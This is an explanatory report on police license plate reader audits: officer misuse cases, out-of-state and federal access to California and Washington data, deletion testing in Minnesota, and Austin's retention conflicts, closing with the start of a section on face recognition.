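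The Apache Junction case came to light because the officer mentioned his search, not because anyone reviewed the log. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Apache Junction officer resigns after using license plate reader* reports that he told police in nearby Casa Grande he had used the readers and seen his wife's vehicle in their city, and that they raised concerns with his department. If he had kept quiet, the search might have gone unnoticed.

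Internal review is hardest when the person misusing the system runs the agency. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief resigned after allegedly using the cameras to track his ex-wife and telling other officers to do the same. His deputy chief also resigned over alleged searches for the same woman. In Jerome County, Idaho law helped a subordinate report his boss. The law requires an audit of plate reader data twice a year to detect and address unauthorized use. The chief deputy said he had notified the attorney general's office in line with that law, according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle*.

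The penalties varied widely even within one state. Deer Park, Texas, suspended an officer for ten days and reassigned him after he allegedly searched for a single plate 165 times. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faces 100 felony counts for allegedly searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A San José officer lost their job for allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim for her abuser, but faced no criminal charges. Some of the difference may come from state law. Georgia prosecutors have charged officers with misuse of a license plate reader system as an offense in itself.

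Many officers resigned during an investigation, which does not necessarily keep them out of policing. A former officer in Emerson, Georgia, faces charges over alleged misuse at two departments.

Utah's police standards council can discipline an officer who has already left the job. In November 2026 the broadcaster KSL reported what appeared to be the state's first publicly known case of plate reader misuse. A detective in Tooele County had looked up the estranged husband of a woman he was seeing and viewed 20 records of where the man's vehicle had been. The council suspended the detective's police certification for 18 months.

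KSL came across the case while surveying more than 30 Utah police agencies, 23 of which replied. Many said they limited access, required a case number or reason, and audited searches, but the details differed greatly. West Jordan police, for example, audited their system weekly. Before KSL's report, members of the Utah Civic Compact, a group that studies plate readers, had heard people argue that misuse was a problem in other states, not in Utah.

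### Why the list cannot give a rate

The Institute for Justice's database doesn't include the number of improper searches or the total number of searches over the same period, so researchers can't use it to calculate how often officers misuse plate readers.

Besides officers misusing searches, its 279 incidents include cameras misreading plates, officers wrongly putting cars on hot lists, and whole departments breaking rules on sharing data. A single entry can cover one lookup, thousands of searches by one deputy, or hundreds of searches by agencies across the country. Some dates are unreliable. The mid-October 2026 version includes an incident dated December 2026, and another entry is dated December 2025 but describes searches made through August 2026.

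The database also leaves out incidents that nobody discovered or made public, so it undercounts them by an unknown amount. It doesn't record the total number of searches either, and Norfolk's officers alone made 230,000 in two years. A few hundred incidents nationwide could mean that misuse is rare, or that few agencies are looking for it.

The distribution of cases is also hard to interpret. Hall County, Georgia, accounts for at least seven entries, including one about a deputy who resigned after an internal audit found off-duty searches. Its deputies may have misused the system more than others did, or the sheriff's office may have checked more thoroughly. A county with no entries may have had no misuse, or nobody may have checked its log. The increase of 82 incidents in about six weeks is ambiguous too, because a new entry can describe old conduct that was only recently discovered.

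Some agencies have audited searches and found no misuse. An audit of searches by police in Pasadena, California, found that they served legitimate law enforcement purposes, according to Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026). Police in Tempe, Arizona, said several audits had found no misuse there. Such audits are stronger evidence against misuse than the lack of misconduct records at the four California agencies, where nobody had been auditing searches. How much stronger depends on how the auditors chose searches and whether they checked the stated reasons against case files. Estimating the misuse rate would require making that check on a random sample of searches from many agencies.

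### What a log can reveal without an honest reason

The Institute for Justice's database includes many cases in which parts of the search record other than the stated reason revealed an officer's misuse. The institute argues that there are too many searches for anyone to establish whether officers' vague reasons are true. Logs would therefore be close to worthless for catching misuse if reviewers had only the reason field.

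A high number of searches for one plate is often the clearest sign of misuse. In Columbus, Ohio, the police suspended an officer during an investigation into hundreds of searches for the same plate. In Whiteside County, Illinois, the sheriff's office put a deputy on leave after reporters contacted it about plates that someone had searched hundreds of times. A reviewer can find such patterns without reading the stated reasons by sorting the log by account and plate, which takes about the same effort for 230,000 searches as for 230.

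A reviewer can also compare the log with personnel records to find searches by people who were not supposed to be working, which no stated reason could justify. An officer in Akron, Ohio, kept searching the Flock network while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old, and again while suspended over sexual assault allegations. In Oakland County, Michigan, a former deputy is under investigation for allegedly using the system after leaving the sheriff's office. Closing accounts promptly would prevent such searches.

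Some users do enter their real purpose in the reason field. When Akron police searched for an activist who had criticized them, they gave the reason as "activist recording," which violated department policy. The entry suggests that whoever typed it either did not expect a reviewer to read it or did not expect one to object.

None of these checks works well against an officer who makes a few searches on duty and gives a plausible reason. The Tooele detective entered the number of a real case that had been closed. Requiring a case number would not have stopped him unless the software also checked whether the case was still active, and a search for repeated lookups might have missed him. Someone had to establish that he had no legitimate reason to run that plate.

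A few searches can also do serious harm. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested an officer who had looked up an undercover investigator's vehicle at the request of a drug suspect. One accurate result could have been enough to expose the investigator. To catch a search like that, a reviewer has to compare the plate with the case the officer claims to be working on. That takes far longer than sorting a log, so an agency that relies on search counts will tend to find the officers who misuse the system most often but miss those who are more careful.

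### When an audit flags an innocent officer

An unusual pattern in a search log is a reason to investigate, but the officer may have a good explanation. In August 2026, two Phoenix-area cities dealt with such patterns within a week of each other, with opposite results.

In Chandler, a routine audit found a use of the Flock system that police could not explain, the first in three years. The city announced on August 7 that it would stop using its 40 fixed Flock cameras, according to the City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). The officer involved later admitted misusing the system and resigned, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chandler police officer admits to misusing Flock camera system and resigns* reports.

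On August 12 the city of Surprise announced that its own routine audit had also "identified an anomaly in the use of the system." It placed an officer on leave and suspended its plate readers while it investigated. On August 26 the police department cleared the officer of misuse, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Surprise Police officer cleared in license plate reader system review*.

The city of Surprise did not publicly name the officer, which limited the damage from the false accusation. But it canceled its contract with Flock and asked the company to remove its equipment about a week before the department cleared the officer, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Surprise cancels Flock contract, asks company to remove all equipment*.

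## Do limits on sharing data with outside agencies hold?

Limits on sharing license plate data have failed repeatedly, and police departments have sometimes taken more than a year to notice. California has barred police from giving this data to out-of-state or federal agencies since 2016. Such agencies have still searched data from Palo Alto, Mountain View and many smaller places, and others have had a California agency run searches for them.

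### What California's law forbids

Senate Bill 34 allows a public agency to share plate data only with "another public agency," and only as the law otherwise permits. The California Department of Justice's own plate reader policy, *General Order 2023-05* (2023), quotes the statute's definition of a public agency, which begins "the state, any city, county, or city and county." In October 2023 Attorney General Rob Bonta advised police that the definition covers only California agencies.

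A month later, the California State Sheriffs' Association and the police chiefs' and peace officers' associations objected in a joint letter, *Response to Information Bulletin No. 2023-DLE-06* (2023). They argued that "the state" could mean any state, because the legislature had not written "this state," but conceded that the wording was "somewhat ambiguous." They also argued that police need to follow human traffickers, burglary crews and child abductors across state lines, and that written agreements with out-of-state agencies could rule out uses such as abortion investigations. The dispute is part of the state's lawsuit against the city of El Cajon, which was still in court in October 2026, according to Coffey's *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* (2026).

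Mountain View and Palo Alto had both adopted policies stricter than the state's law, but outsiders searched their data anyway, so this disagreement doesn't explain those searches.

### How outsiders get access

On Flock's platform, an agency groups its cameras into a network and decides which other agencies can see it. An administrator approves access requests one by one or sets the software to approve them automatically. Users at an approved agency can then search whenever they like, according to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026). If agency A shares with agency B, and B shares with agency C, that doesn't let C search A's data.

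Outside agencies have gained access to data despite California's rule in three ways. Some departments chose settings that opened their networks too widely, such as a nationwide search feature that Flock offered in California until March 2025. In other cases, a California agency with permission to search ran searches for an agency without permission. Police in some cities say that Flock enabled access without telling them. Search logs don't record changes to settings, so they often can't show whether the department or Flock opened the network.

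### Mountain View and Palo Alto

Mountain View required its police chief or a designee to approve every agency that searched its license plate data, and about 75 had approval. But a setting that allowed statewide searches had been on since the first camera went live in August 2024. More than 250 unapproved California agencies ran roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). Those searches broke the city's policy but not the state's ban on sharing data outside California.

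A nationwide setting did breach the state ban. It was on from August to November 2024, when the city had one working camera. Federal agencies that searched in that period included the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and an Air Force base in Virginia.

The police had mainly been auditing their own officers' searches. They had also checked outside searches at random intervals and found no violations, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026). The department discovered the problem only when it reviewed the whole network log, partly because the newspaper had requested search records in July 2025. Police Chief Mike Canfield said he couldn't explain why it wasn't caught sooner. The department turned off the statewide setting on January 5, 2026.

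The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) blamed Flock for turning on the nationwide setting without permission. Three weeks later, the police told the city council that an administrator could switch either feature on or off with one click, and that Flock could not say how the features had been enabled because it had no logs of such changes from then. The police also said Flock had never mentioned the features in training or meetings. The city's account may well be true, but no record can confirm who turned the features on.

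In Palo Alto, an outside agency that wanted the city's camera data was supposed to apply in writing, get the police chief's approval and sign an agreement. From July 2023 to October 2024, Flock's nationwide search feature let agencies search the data without taking any of these steps. Agencies from nearly every state ran searches that included the city's cameras, The Almanac reported, based on records requested by the Palo Alto Weekly. An account named "Flock Safety Sales" also ran such searches. The police said they had not known about the feature until December 2025, more than a year after Flock had switched it off for the city.

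Police Chief James Reifschneider said Flock had confirmed that none of these searches returned any Palo Alto data. He also said the feature required a full plate number, so outsiders couldn't use it to browse the city's cameras. It is unclear how Flock could confirm that the searches returned no Palo Alto data, because the company told Mountain View that it hadn't kept the records needed to answer the same question for August to November 2024, a period that overlaps with Palo Alto's.

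Palo Alto also had trouble finding an independent auditor. Baker Tilly, the consulting firm that runs the city auditor's office, recused itself because Flock is one of its clients. The police began publishing redacted search logs every month, including searches by outside agencies.

San Diego found a similar problem much sooner. A Flock error at launch let other California agencies search the city's data from December 29, 2023, to January 17, 2024, according to the San Diego Police Department (2025). An internal audit found the error, and the department fixed the setting immediately. It initially left the episode out of its annual surveillance report, then added it and resubmitted the report.

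### San Francisco's 299 searches

*Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) cites a San Francisco Standard investigation which found that the city's police let out-of-state agencies search its Flock license-plate data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025. In May 2026, a routine police audit found that a California agency with permitted access had run searches for others.

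That agency was the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among federal, state and local agencies. The audit found 299 improper searches over about a year. Police Chief Derrick Lew described the findings to the San Francisco Police Commission (2026) on June 17. Analysts from the Western States Information Network, a federally funded intelligence-sharing group, had run the searches through the center's access at the request of out-of-state and federal agencies. The network said the analysts had not known that California law prohibited this. The police cut off the center's access when they discovered the searches, and both organizations still had no access in June.

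KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that the 299 searches made up 0.005 percent of all inquiries over the period, which implies a total of about six million. The log entries for these searches mentioned the outside agencies, and analysts who didn't know the rule had no reason to leave them out. The true number of improper searches may be higher, because an analyst who did know the rule could have hidden an outside agency's involvement by typing only "investigation."

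The audit also couldn't show what the outside agencies had received. "We don't know of those queries what generated a real hit," Lew said, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026). The police found no reference to immigration enforcement or reproductive rights. They also said the federal agencies involved did not include ICE or its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (2026).

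Each of the 299 searches also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, so hundreds of other logs should show them. Some of the center's searches on behalf of federal agencies had been visible in other cities' logs for months. The Ark, a newspaper in Marin County, reviewed logs from the small city of Belvedere for October to December 2025 and found that the center had given "Spokane DEA, drugs" as a reason for searching, apparently for a Drug Enforcement Administration office in Washington State. In Santa Ana, the news outlet Inadvertent found at least 80 searches by the center for the US Department of Justice and its agencies. The city's police spokesperson responded that the center was a California entity subject to state law, which did not explain why it had been searching on behalf of federal agencies.

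Flock denied that its system had failed in San Francisco, saying that authorized users had made the searches. The company said no federal or out-of-state agency had direct access, and that the police had found the searches in Flock's audit logs. "This is how accountability is designed to work," its spokesperson told KTVU. The logs did make the discovery possible, but only after the searches had gone on for about a year.

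Lew defended the cameras as an everyday tool and credited them with helping to reduce crime. Even as Mountain View shut its cameras down, Canfield also called plate readers essential and cited burglaries and a kidnapping that they had helped to investigate.

### Ten agencies in Northern California

The highest reported shares of barred searches come from a review by the advocacy group Secure Justice. Its *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1*, published in November 2026, examined logs, contracts and policies from ten agencies in far Northern California. In nine of them, the group found searches by out-of-state or federal agencies, which the attorney general's guidance doesn't count as public agencies under the law.

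| Agency | Share of outside searches made by out-of-state or federal agencies |
|---|---|
| Napa | 0% |
| Grass Valley | 0.0013% |
| Rocklin | 0.85% |
| Placer County Sheriff's Office | 3.1% |
| Oroville | 3.7% |
| Fort Bragg | 4.2% |
| Elk Grove | 16.7% |
| Lakeport | 17.7% |
| Auburn | 29.9% |
| Rohnert Park | 34.6% |

Rohnert Park's share is 665,365 of 1,924,949 outside searches. In Auburn, police from Houston, Texas, searched more often than any California agency. Napa's zero is weak evidence of compliance because the city has used Flock since 2022 but provided logs only for April 2026. Fort Bragg, Grass Valley and Lakeport also provided incomplete logs, so their true figures are probably higher.

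Adding the agencies' search totals together would count some searches more than once. If a Houston detective looked for one plate across all the networks that Houston police can reach, Rohnert Park, Auburn and Lakeport would each log that search, and the sum would count it three times. Most such searches cover far more than three networks. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a campaign against the cameras, describes a sample of 300,000 searches that reached a rural county in North Carolina. More than 84 percent of them covered over 1,000 networks at once.

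Secure Justice therefore compared shares, which avoids the double counting, but the agencies still aren't fully comparable because their logs cover anywhere from one month to about 55 months. An agency whose log includes time before March 2025, when Flock removed nationwide search, could have a much higher share than one whose log starts later, even if both had the same settings throughout.

The group also takes a side in this dispute, which matters when weighing its conclusions. Its executive director, Brian Hofer, wrote the review and told KTVU in June that the group would sue San Francisco again over its plate readers. In the review, he calls the law "not ambiguous," although police associations dispute its meaning. The counts come from the agencies' own logs, which others can request to check them. The group obtained Elk Grove's logs through another activist group. A logged search shows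 that an agency looked for a vehicle, but not whether it found anything or what it did with the result.

### Federal searches in Washington State

Immigration agencies gained access to plate reader data through the same routes in Washington State. For *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), the University of Washington Center for Human Rights requested Flock search logs and sharing settings from 48 police agencies and reviewed records from more than 30. Washington had no plate reader law at the time, but its Keep Washington Working law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement.

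At least eight agencies had shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025, which the researchers called the "front door." The logs of ten other police departments contained Border Patrol searches that the departments had not explicitly authorized, which the researchers called the "back door." They could not establish whether those departments had turned on nationwide search without understanding its effect, or whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access. Flock had attributed similar searches in Colorado to a pilot program with US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. The company later admitted that it had "communicated poorly" and given inaccurate information.

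In a "side door" search, a local officer runs a search for an agency without access to the data. On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office made two searches with "ICE" as the reason. The searches covered 89 networks and appeared in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies. The researchers thought this almost certainly broke state law. The Border Patrol's own searches are harder to judge because it gave "immigration" as the reason for some, drug trafficking or money laundering for others, and only "investigation" for many.

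A department's sharing list did not reliably show who had access to its data. Renton's list included no organizations outside Washington, but the Border Patrol had searched its cameras. Renton's officers had searched up to 6,511 networks at a time, although the department's list showed only 91 organizations sharing data with it. Olympia and Mount Vernon also listed only Washington agencies, but their logs contained no Border Patrol searches or other searches that mentioned immigration, a difference from Renton that the lists alone would not have shown.

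Some departments had apparently never looked at their logs of outside searches. Five cities refused to release reports of these searches, arguing that they were not public records because the police had not reviewed them. Sedro-Woolley said it had never run the reports, so no records existed.

### What Flock changed

Flock stopped California agencies from using nationwide search in March 2025, and in June 2025 it blocked them from creating new sharing relationships with agencies outside the state. It left existing relationships in place but urged agencies to end them. In a February 2026 email to Palo Alto police, Flock wrote that California agencies could no longer share data outside the state, "either deliberately or by mistake."

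These changes seem to have reduced out-of-state sharing through open settings. The San Mateo grand jury found no agency in the county sharing with an out-of-state organization as of December 2025, and it reported in August 2026 that El Cajon was the only California agency still doing so. A default that blocks the sharing is also more dependable than expecting each police department to find and understand the right setting. But departments still depend heavily on Flock to keep that default in place. Of the 14 Flock contracts the grand jury reviewed, only one explicitly required the company to follow California's rules on plate data.

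Flock's changes did not stop officers from searching on behalf of others, and some of the changes have made these searches harder to find. In December 2025 the company required officers to choose an offense type from a menu and blocked them from entering certain words related to immigration or reproductive health as reasons. According to The Ark, an officer whose reason is rejected can pick another and run the same search. Outside reviewers had relied on entries such as "DEA assist" to find these searches, but many agencies have stopped filling in the optional text box where officers wrote them.

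Flock also removed license plates and officers' names from the logs of outside searches that agencies receive, citing officer safety and the integrity of investigations. To find out who ran a search, an agency must now contact the searcher's department and quote a code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's director of investigations told The Ark that the change violates California's requirement to record usernames. In April 2026 Flock introduced an automated tool that alerts administrators to unusual patterns of use. The tool might help spot searches made for others, but the grand jury still considered them hard to detect from a log.

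### Why departments can't check outside searches

A department can question its own officers about a search, compare the search with their case files and discipline them, but it can't do any of this with an outside user. The grand jury noted that case numbers don't help either, because California's police agencies don't share a case management system. A reviewer in San Mateo can't look up a case number from Riverside, for example. Partner agencies' audits of their own searches could provide indirect assurance, but Los Angeles's agreements don't require them.

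The number of searches is also overwhelming. The North Carolina county received 6.4 million searches from 4,129 agencies in five months, according to DeFlock The USA. In Bluffton, South Carolina, civilians review local officers' searches every quarter, but not searches by outside agencies.

Outside agencies searched data from Tiburon, a small town near San Francisco, 1.22 million times between July and December 2025. Police Chief Michelle Jean checked those searches for terms such as "ICE" and "DEA" and reported that 23 agencies had made potentially illegal searches. The Ark examined the same six months and counted 16,029 such searches by 41 agencies. It estimated that the town's keyword search would have found only about 500 of them.

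The newspaper's count depends on a broad definition that includes searches for local task forces with federal agents as members. Two Southern California sheriff's offices made 96 percent of the searches it flagged. Jean argued that a search reason mentioning a federal agency doesn't prove that anyone shared data illegally. Tiburon could not tell from its log whether anyone had. It wrote to 21 agencies for explanations and had no record of any reply. Its new policy is to check at least five of the more than 200,000 outside searches each month.

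A more practical approach is to share data with fewer agencies. Nearby Mill Valley cut access to six agencies in November 2025. The Ark found 1,013 searches with apparent federal links in the city's October log and none in November or December. But sharing less means fewer investigators can use the data when a suspect drives through town, and San Mateo County's police agencies disagree about whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. In April 2026, Woodside shared its data with three other agencies, and San Bruno with 335.

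## Are records deleted on time, and what does deletion do to auditing?

A search can find only what the system still holds, so deleting old data limits the harm when rules on access and sharing fail. Minnesota requires outside audits of deletion, and auditors at five police agencies there found no sightings kept past their deletion deadline. But they could not check copies that officers had downloaded, and they did not examine what the vendors held. In Austin, prompt deletion erased figures that the city's auditors needed.

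### Three kinds of record

Sightings, hot lists and search logs each need their own deletion rule.

Most sightings are of drivers who aren't suspected of anything, which is the main reason to delete them quickly. Minnesota allows sightings to be kept for 60 days, or longer if they are part of an active investigation. Among the departments that Austin's auditors surveyed, Dallas and Fort Worth kept sightings for 30 days and Houston for a year. Sightings can still exist after the limit if someone exports them or the vendor keeps a copy.

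Deleting sightings too soon can hurt people accused of crimes, since a sighting might show that a defendant's car was somewhere else. The Beltrami County Sheriff's Office policy, printed in Rampart Audit's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2025), requires staff to preserve data if someone facing a charge asks in writing and states that the data may help clear them. The policy also lets people in a state protection program for victims of violence have their data destroyed early.

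A hot list entry should last as long as police want the vehicle. If it stays too long, officers may stop a driver for no reason, and if it is removed too soon, the cameras won't flag a car that police are still looking for. Beltrami County's policy tells staff to remove a manual entry "as soon as practicable" once nothing justifies it, so removal depends on someone remembering to do it. In Marin and Sacramento, nobody removed such entries for years. Removing an entry can also erase the evidence of why police wanted the car. Austin avoided this by requiring a form for every plate officers asked to add by hand, so its auditors could later count 27 requests and 20 approvals.

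Search logs have to be kept longer than the time between audits. Minnesota's audits take place every two years, and Rampart Audit, a firm that conducts many of them, recommends keeping logs for at least 30 months. If an agency kept them for exactly 24 months, it would start deleting the earliest logs on the day the audit period ended, possibly before the auditor had read them. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Audit Protocols* require the department to keep logs for at least two years or until a court has decided any related case.

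### Looking for data that should be gone

*Minnesota Statutes 2024 13.824* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2024), the state's plate reader law, requires each agency to arrange an independent audit every two years. The auditor must check, among other things, whether the agency destroys data as required.

The most direct test of deletion is to search for records that should be gone. The consultancy Code 4 Group did this in Fridley, whose police had used two plate reader systems. According to its *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Audit Report* (2024), the consultancy could not retrieve any sightings more than 60 days old from either system. It also confirmed that the search logs were still searchable, which matters because a system that deleted everything, logs included, would pass the first test.

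Other auditors ran similar checks. Lembcke's *Independent Audit Report* (2025) says queries at the Anoka County Sheriff's Office found nothing older than its 30-day limit. Minnesota Security Consortium's *Minnesota State Patrol 2023 ALPR Audit* (2024) checked that each of the patrol's six readers was set to delete data after two days, then found no sightings older than that. KNSI reported that an April 2026 audit of St. Cloud's police also found no overdue data.

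Some reviews relied on weaker evidence. In St. Paul, the auditor accepted a screenshot from the police of the deletion setting, according to LOGIS's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Biennial Audit Results Report* (2025). Such a screenshot doesn't show whether the software actually deleted the records.

Someone complained that two Utah police agencies might be keeping license plate reader data too long, including in databases they no longer used. According to the State of Utah's *Automatic License Plate Readers*, both agencies said their vendor automatically deleted the data after nine months, and the reviewer accepted this without testing it. But the vendor's current settings could not show whether an abandoned database still held old data. The reviewer also found that neither agency had set the retention schedule that state records law requires.

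### Copies that a deletion test misses

A search that finds nothing covers only the database searched. Rampart Audit encountered this limit in October 2025 at the Paul Bunyan Drug Task Force, which operates 13 Flock cameras in northern Minnesota under the Beltrami County Sheriff's Office. The task force's commander ran a report for sightings more than 30 days old and found none.

The auditors had also planned to review data that users had exported from the system. They couldn't, because Flock's software let any authorized user export sightings without recording it. Task force staff routinely moved data they needed for longer investigations to a county server by hand. Minnesota law requires agencies to log each time they share or disseminate data. Rampart Audit concluded that downloads probably counted as sharing or dissemination, and listed the missing records as the only exception to the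 task force's compliance.

The log would still show the search that came before an export, but not whether the user saved the results. An officer could download sightings of an ex-partner on the twenty-ninth day and keep them for years, and the test for overdue data would not detect the copy. The commander had asked Flock to restrict exports and record them.

Auditors have even less access to the copies that vendors keep. In written testimony to Minnesota's legislature, Rampart Audit (2025) said that its audits, done every two years, cover only the data in an agency's own system. The firm thought checking vendors made sense only in response to a concern or complaint. It suggested that lawmakers deter misuse by fining vendors or barring them from working with the state's police.

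Flock says that customers do not have to rely on its word alone that it deletes license plate data. The company's head of customer experience writes in *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?* (Colwell, 2026) that Amazon's cloud service deletes sightings automatically and that a tamper-resistant log records each deletion. Outside auditors test the process every year. Their tests are potentially much better evidence than a screenshot, because the auditors can examine what happens on the vendor's side.

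But customers must sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the audit reports, so a resident or reporter can't use them to check a police department's claims. Police departments might not ask for them. Minneapolis police had never requested such reports from their own plate reader vendor, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Minneapolis Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Program Report* (2026).

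### How Austin lost its scan totals

Austin had the shortest retention period of the seven cities its auditors compared. Police had recommended keeping license plate sightings for 30 days or longer, but in June 2023 the city council chose seven days, according to Community Impact's *Council clears return of license plate readers for Austin police* (2023). The council also wanted to know how many plates the cameras scanned during the trial. That total would help the council judge how many drivers the police were recording for each stolen car or wanted person they found.

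The two requirements conflicted because Flock deleted the scans after seven days and staff had to count them before then. Someone at the police department or Flock had to pull the data by hand every week. According to the Austin Office of the City Auditor, staff missed some of these pulls in each of the three quarters it examined, which left gaps of half a day to several weeks.

The auditors attributed the gaps to poor scheduling and a misunderstanding of the deletion period. The police partly blamed Flock. They said the company had told them before the launch that it would keep the scan records for 30 days, but in their first quarterly audit they found only seven days' worth.

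The department filled the gaps with estimates, for a total of about 75 million scans from March to December 2024. The auditors could verify only the 11 million from cameras in patrol cars, supplied by another vendor, Axon. That left about 64 million, or 85 percent of the total, unverified. Even the verified number overstates how many cars passed the cameras, because an Axon camera may scan the same plate repeatedly while the patrol car follows a car in traffic.

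The auditors could still check how police had used the system after the scans were deleted, because the stop forms and search logs remained.

Starting November 11, 2024, both vendors automatically sent the department a complete set of scan records every week. Staff then removed the plate numbers and kept the rest for the audit. This let them count scans after the seven-day limit without keeping a searchable history of each car. The police told the auditors that their operations had caused no gaps since the change.

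The new method relied on staff to remove the plate numbers by hand. If they forgot, the audit file would become a copy of the data that the city had promised to delete. The auditors recommended automating this step as well. Without the plate numbers, a later reviewer can recount the scans but can't check whether the camera read a particular plate correctly.

If an auditor needs only totals, the agency can produce them before the scans are deleted and keep nothing else. The Paul Bunyan commander generates a monthly report of the number of plates scanned and the number of matches over the previous 30 days, and keeps it for at least two years. But the system deletes scans after 30 days, so if the commander runs the report a day late, a day's scans will be missing from the total.

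### What Austin's vendor could keep

The auditors also warned that Flock's contract might let it keep some data after the seven days. Section 4.4 gave the company a "perpetual" license to use "Aggregated Data" to improve its products and for "crime prevention efforts," among other purposes. The contract described this as anonymous data from which Flock had removed personal identifying information, but did not define that term.

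The missing definition matters because people can disagree about whether a plate number identifies a person. A plate number doesn't contain a name, but police can look up the registered owner in seconds. If Flock decided that plate numbers were not personal information, it could arguably keep them along with the times and places of sightings. It could perhaps make the same argument for keeping a photograph of a car with distinctive damage or stickers.

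The auditors feared that other police agencies could then get the data from Flock. They wrote that if an agency asked, the company would have to hand over anything that could help an investigation. That investigation might concern immigration or reproductive care, and the council had ruled out using Austin's data for either. The same section let Flock disclose the city's data, including footage, to law enforcement for investigations.

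The warning was about what the contract allowed, and the audit found no case of it happening, the Austin Chronicle reported. Council member Vanessa Fuentes complained that the city's lawyers had negotiated a contract that didn't match the council's resolution. Her colleague Chito Vela said the city would have to remove the language from any extension.

Flock's contract with Medina, Washington, defines aggregated data more tightly, as data that Flock has permanently altered so that nobody can identify a person "directly or indirectly." A plate number would probably fail that test, since it indirectly identifies the owner. But the city would still need some way to check what Flock had kept.

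The broad right to disclose data was not unique to Austin. The American Civil Liberties Union reports that its Massachusetts branch found it in Flock's default agreement with police departments. Flock revised its standard terms in August 2026. Haley (2026), Flock's chief legal officer, writes in *Building on Trust* that the new version makes unauthorized sharing of customer data a breach of contract and clarifies what the company must delete when a contract ends. Haley adds that the changes do not alter contracts that customers negotiated separately.

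### Flock's new seven-day default

In August 2026 Flock also cut its default retention period from 30 days to match Austin's. Existing customers keep their current periods. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026), Flock's chief executive, justifies the change with a company analysis of searches. It found that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate took place within a week.

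That figure leaves out searches for a full plate number, which an officer would use to trace a known person's car. Flock also stated the figure more broadly, as "roughly 90 percent of all searches," in a statement quoted by the ACLU of Maine, but the narrower analysis can't support that claim. In Los Angeles in 2019, half of the searches that state auditors analyzed were for images more than a year old, so the need for older data may also vary between departments.

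The effect of the new default will depend on Evidence Mode, a feature that keeps selected data for longer. Langley describes detectives choosing specific sightings to preserve for an active investigation. The statement quoted by the ACLU of Maine suggests that the system preserves data automatically whenever a search "is tied to a case number." Flock also plans to require a case code for all police searches by the end of 2026. If every search with a code triggered preservation, the system could routinely keep the sightings officers had looked up for more than seven days, including those from improper searches. An auditor would then also need to check whether each preserved item belonged to a case that was still open.

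### Keeping search logs longer than the data

These cases support deleting sightings quickly, to limit what someone misusing the system can learn about a person's movements. They also support keeping search logs for longer, because auditors can take years to find misuse. The alleged searches in Haines City, for example, went on for almost two years. Logs of exports and settings need to be kept as long as search logs. Mountain View could not establish who had opened its network in 2024 because Flock had no record of changes to the settings.

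The objection to keeping logs of license plate searches is that the logs are also sensitive, and Los Angeles police keep theirs for at least five years. If detectives look up a witness, or a suspect they later clear, the entry links that person's car to a criminal investigation long after the case ends. If an officer uses the searches to stalk someone, the victim's plate may appear in the log hundreds of times. In Minnesota, log data is public unless another law classifies it otherwise, according to the State of Minnesota's *ALPR Overview*.

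A detailed log can also defeat the purpose of deletion. Minnesota requires agencies to record the system's responses as well as the queries. If a response includes the times and places where cameras saw a car, a log kept for 30 months preserves locations that the law requires agencies to delete within 60 days. But if the log omits the responses, auditors can't tell what a misuser learned. San Francisco's police could not say which of the 299 improper searches had found anything. Recording the number of sightings each search returned, without the sightings themselves, would show which searches found something and reveal much less about the driver.

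Removing plate numbers from the log would protect drivers further, but it would also hide repeated searches for the same car. An agency could instead replace each plate with a consistent code that only an auditor can reverse. A reviewer could then see that one officer had looked up the same car 700 times, but not whose car it was, and the auditor could identify the plate if there was a reason to investigate. The time and stated reason for a search might still point to a person, so logs also need a deletion date, set late enough for the next audit and any open investigation to finish.

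## Do police follow their rules on face recognition and generative AI?

Police have often broken the main rule on face recognition, which is that officers must find independent evidence before arresting someone the software has picked out. Reporters examined records from 23 American departments and found that 15 had arrested people without such evidence. British regulators have found better controls at some forces, but they looked mainly at procedures. There is less evidence on generative AI. In the best-documented case, a British police chief wrongly told Parliament that his force did not use AI.

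License plate policies mostly limit the reasons officers may run a search. The face recognition and generative AI rules in this section cover what officers do after the software produces a result, which a search log may not record at all.

### How a face recognition search works

A detective usually starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It compares this template with those of known people, often made from mug shots, and lists the closest candidates. The detective or a trained examiner may then choose one person from the list to investigate. British police call this retrospective face recognition. In live face recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past, software compares their faces with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone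 who triggers an alert.

A retrospective search can return plausible candidates even when the person in the picture isn't in the database. The system in St. Louis, Missouri, holds more than 250,000 mug shots, so a search there finds the closest faces among people local police have arrested.

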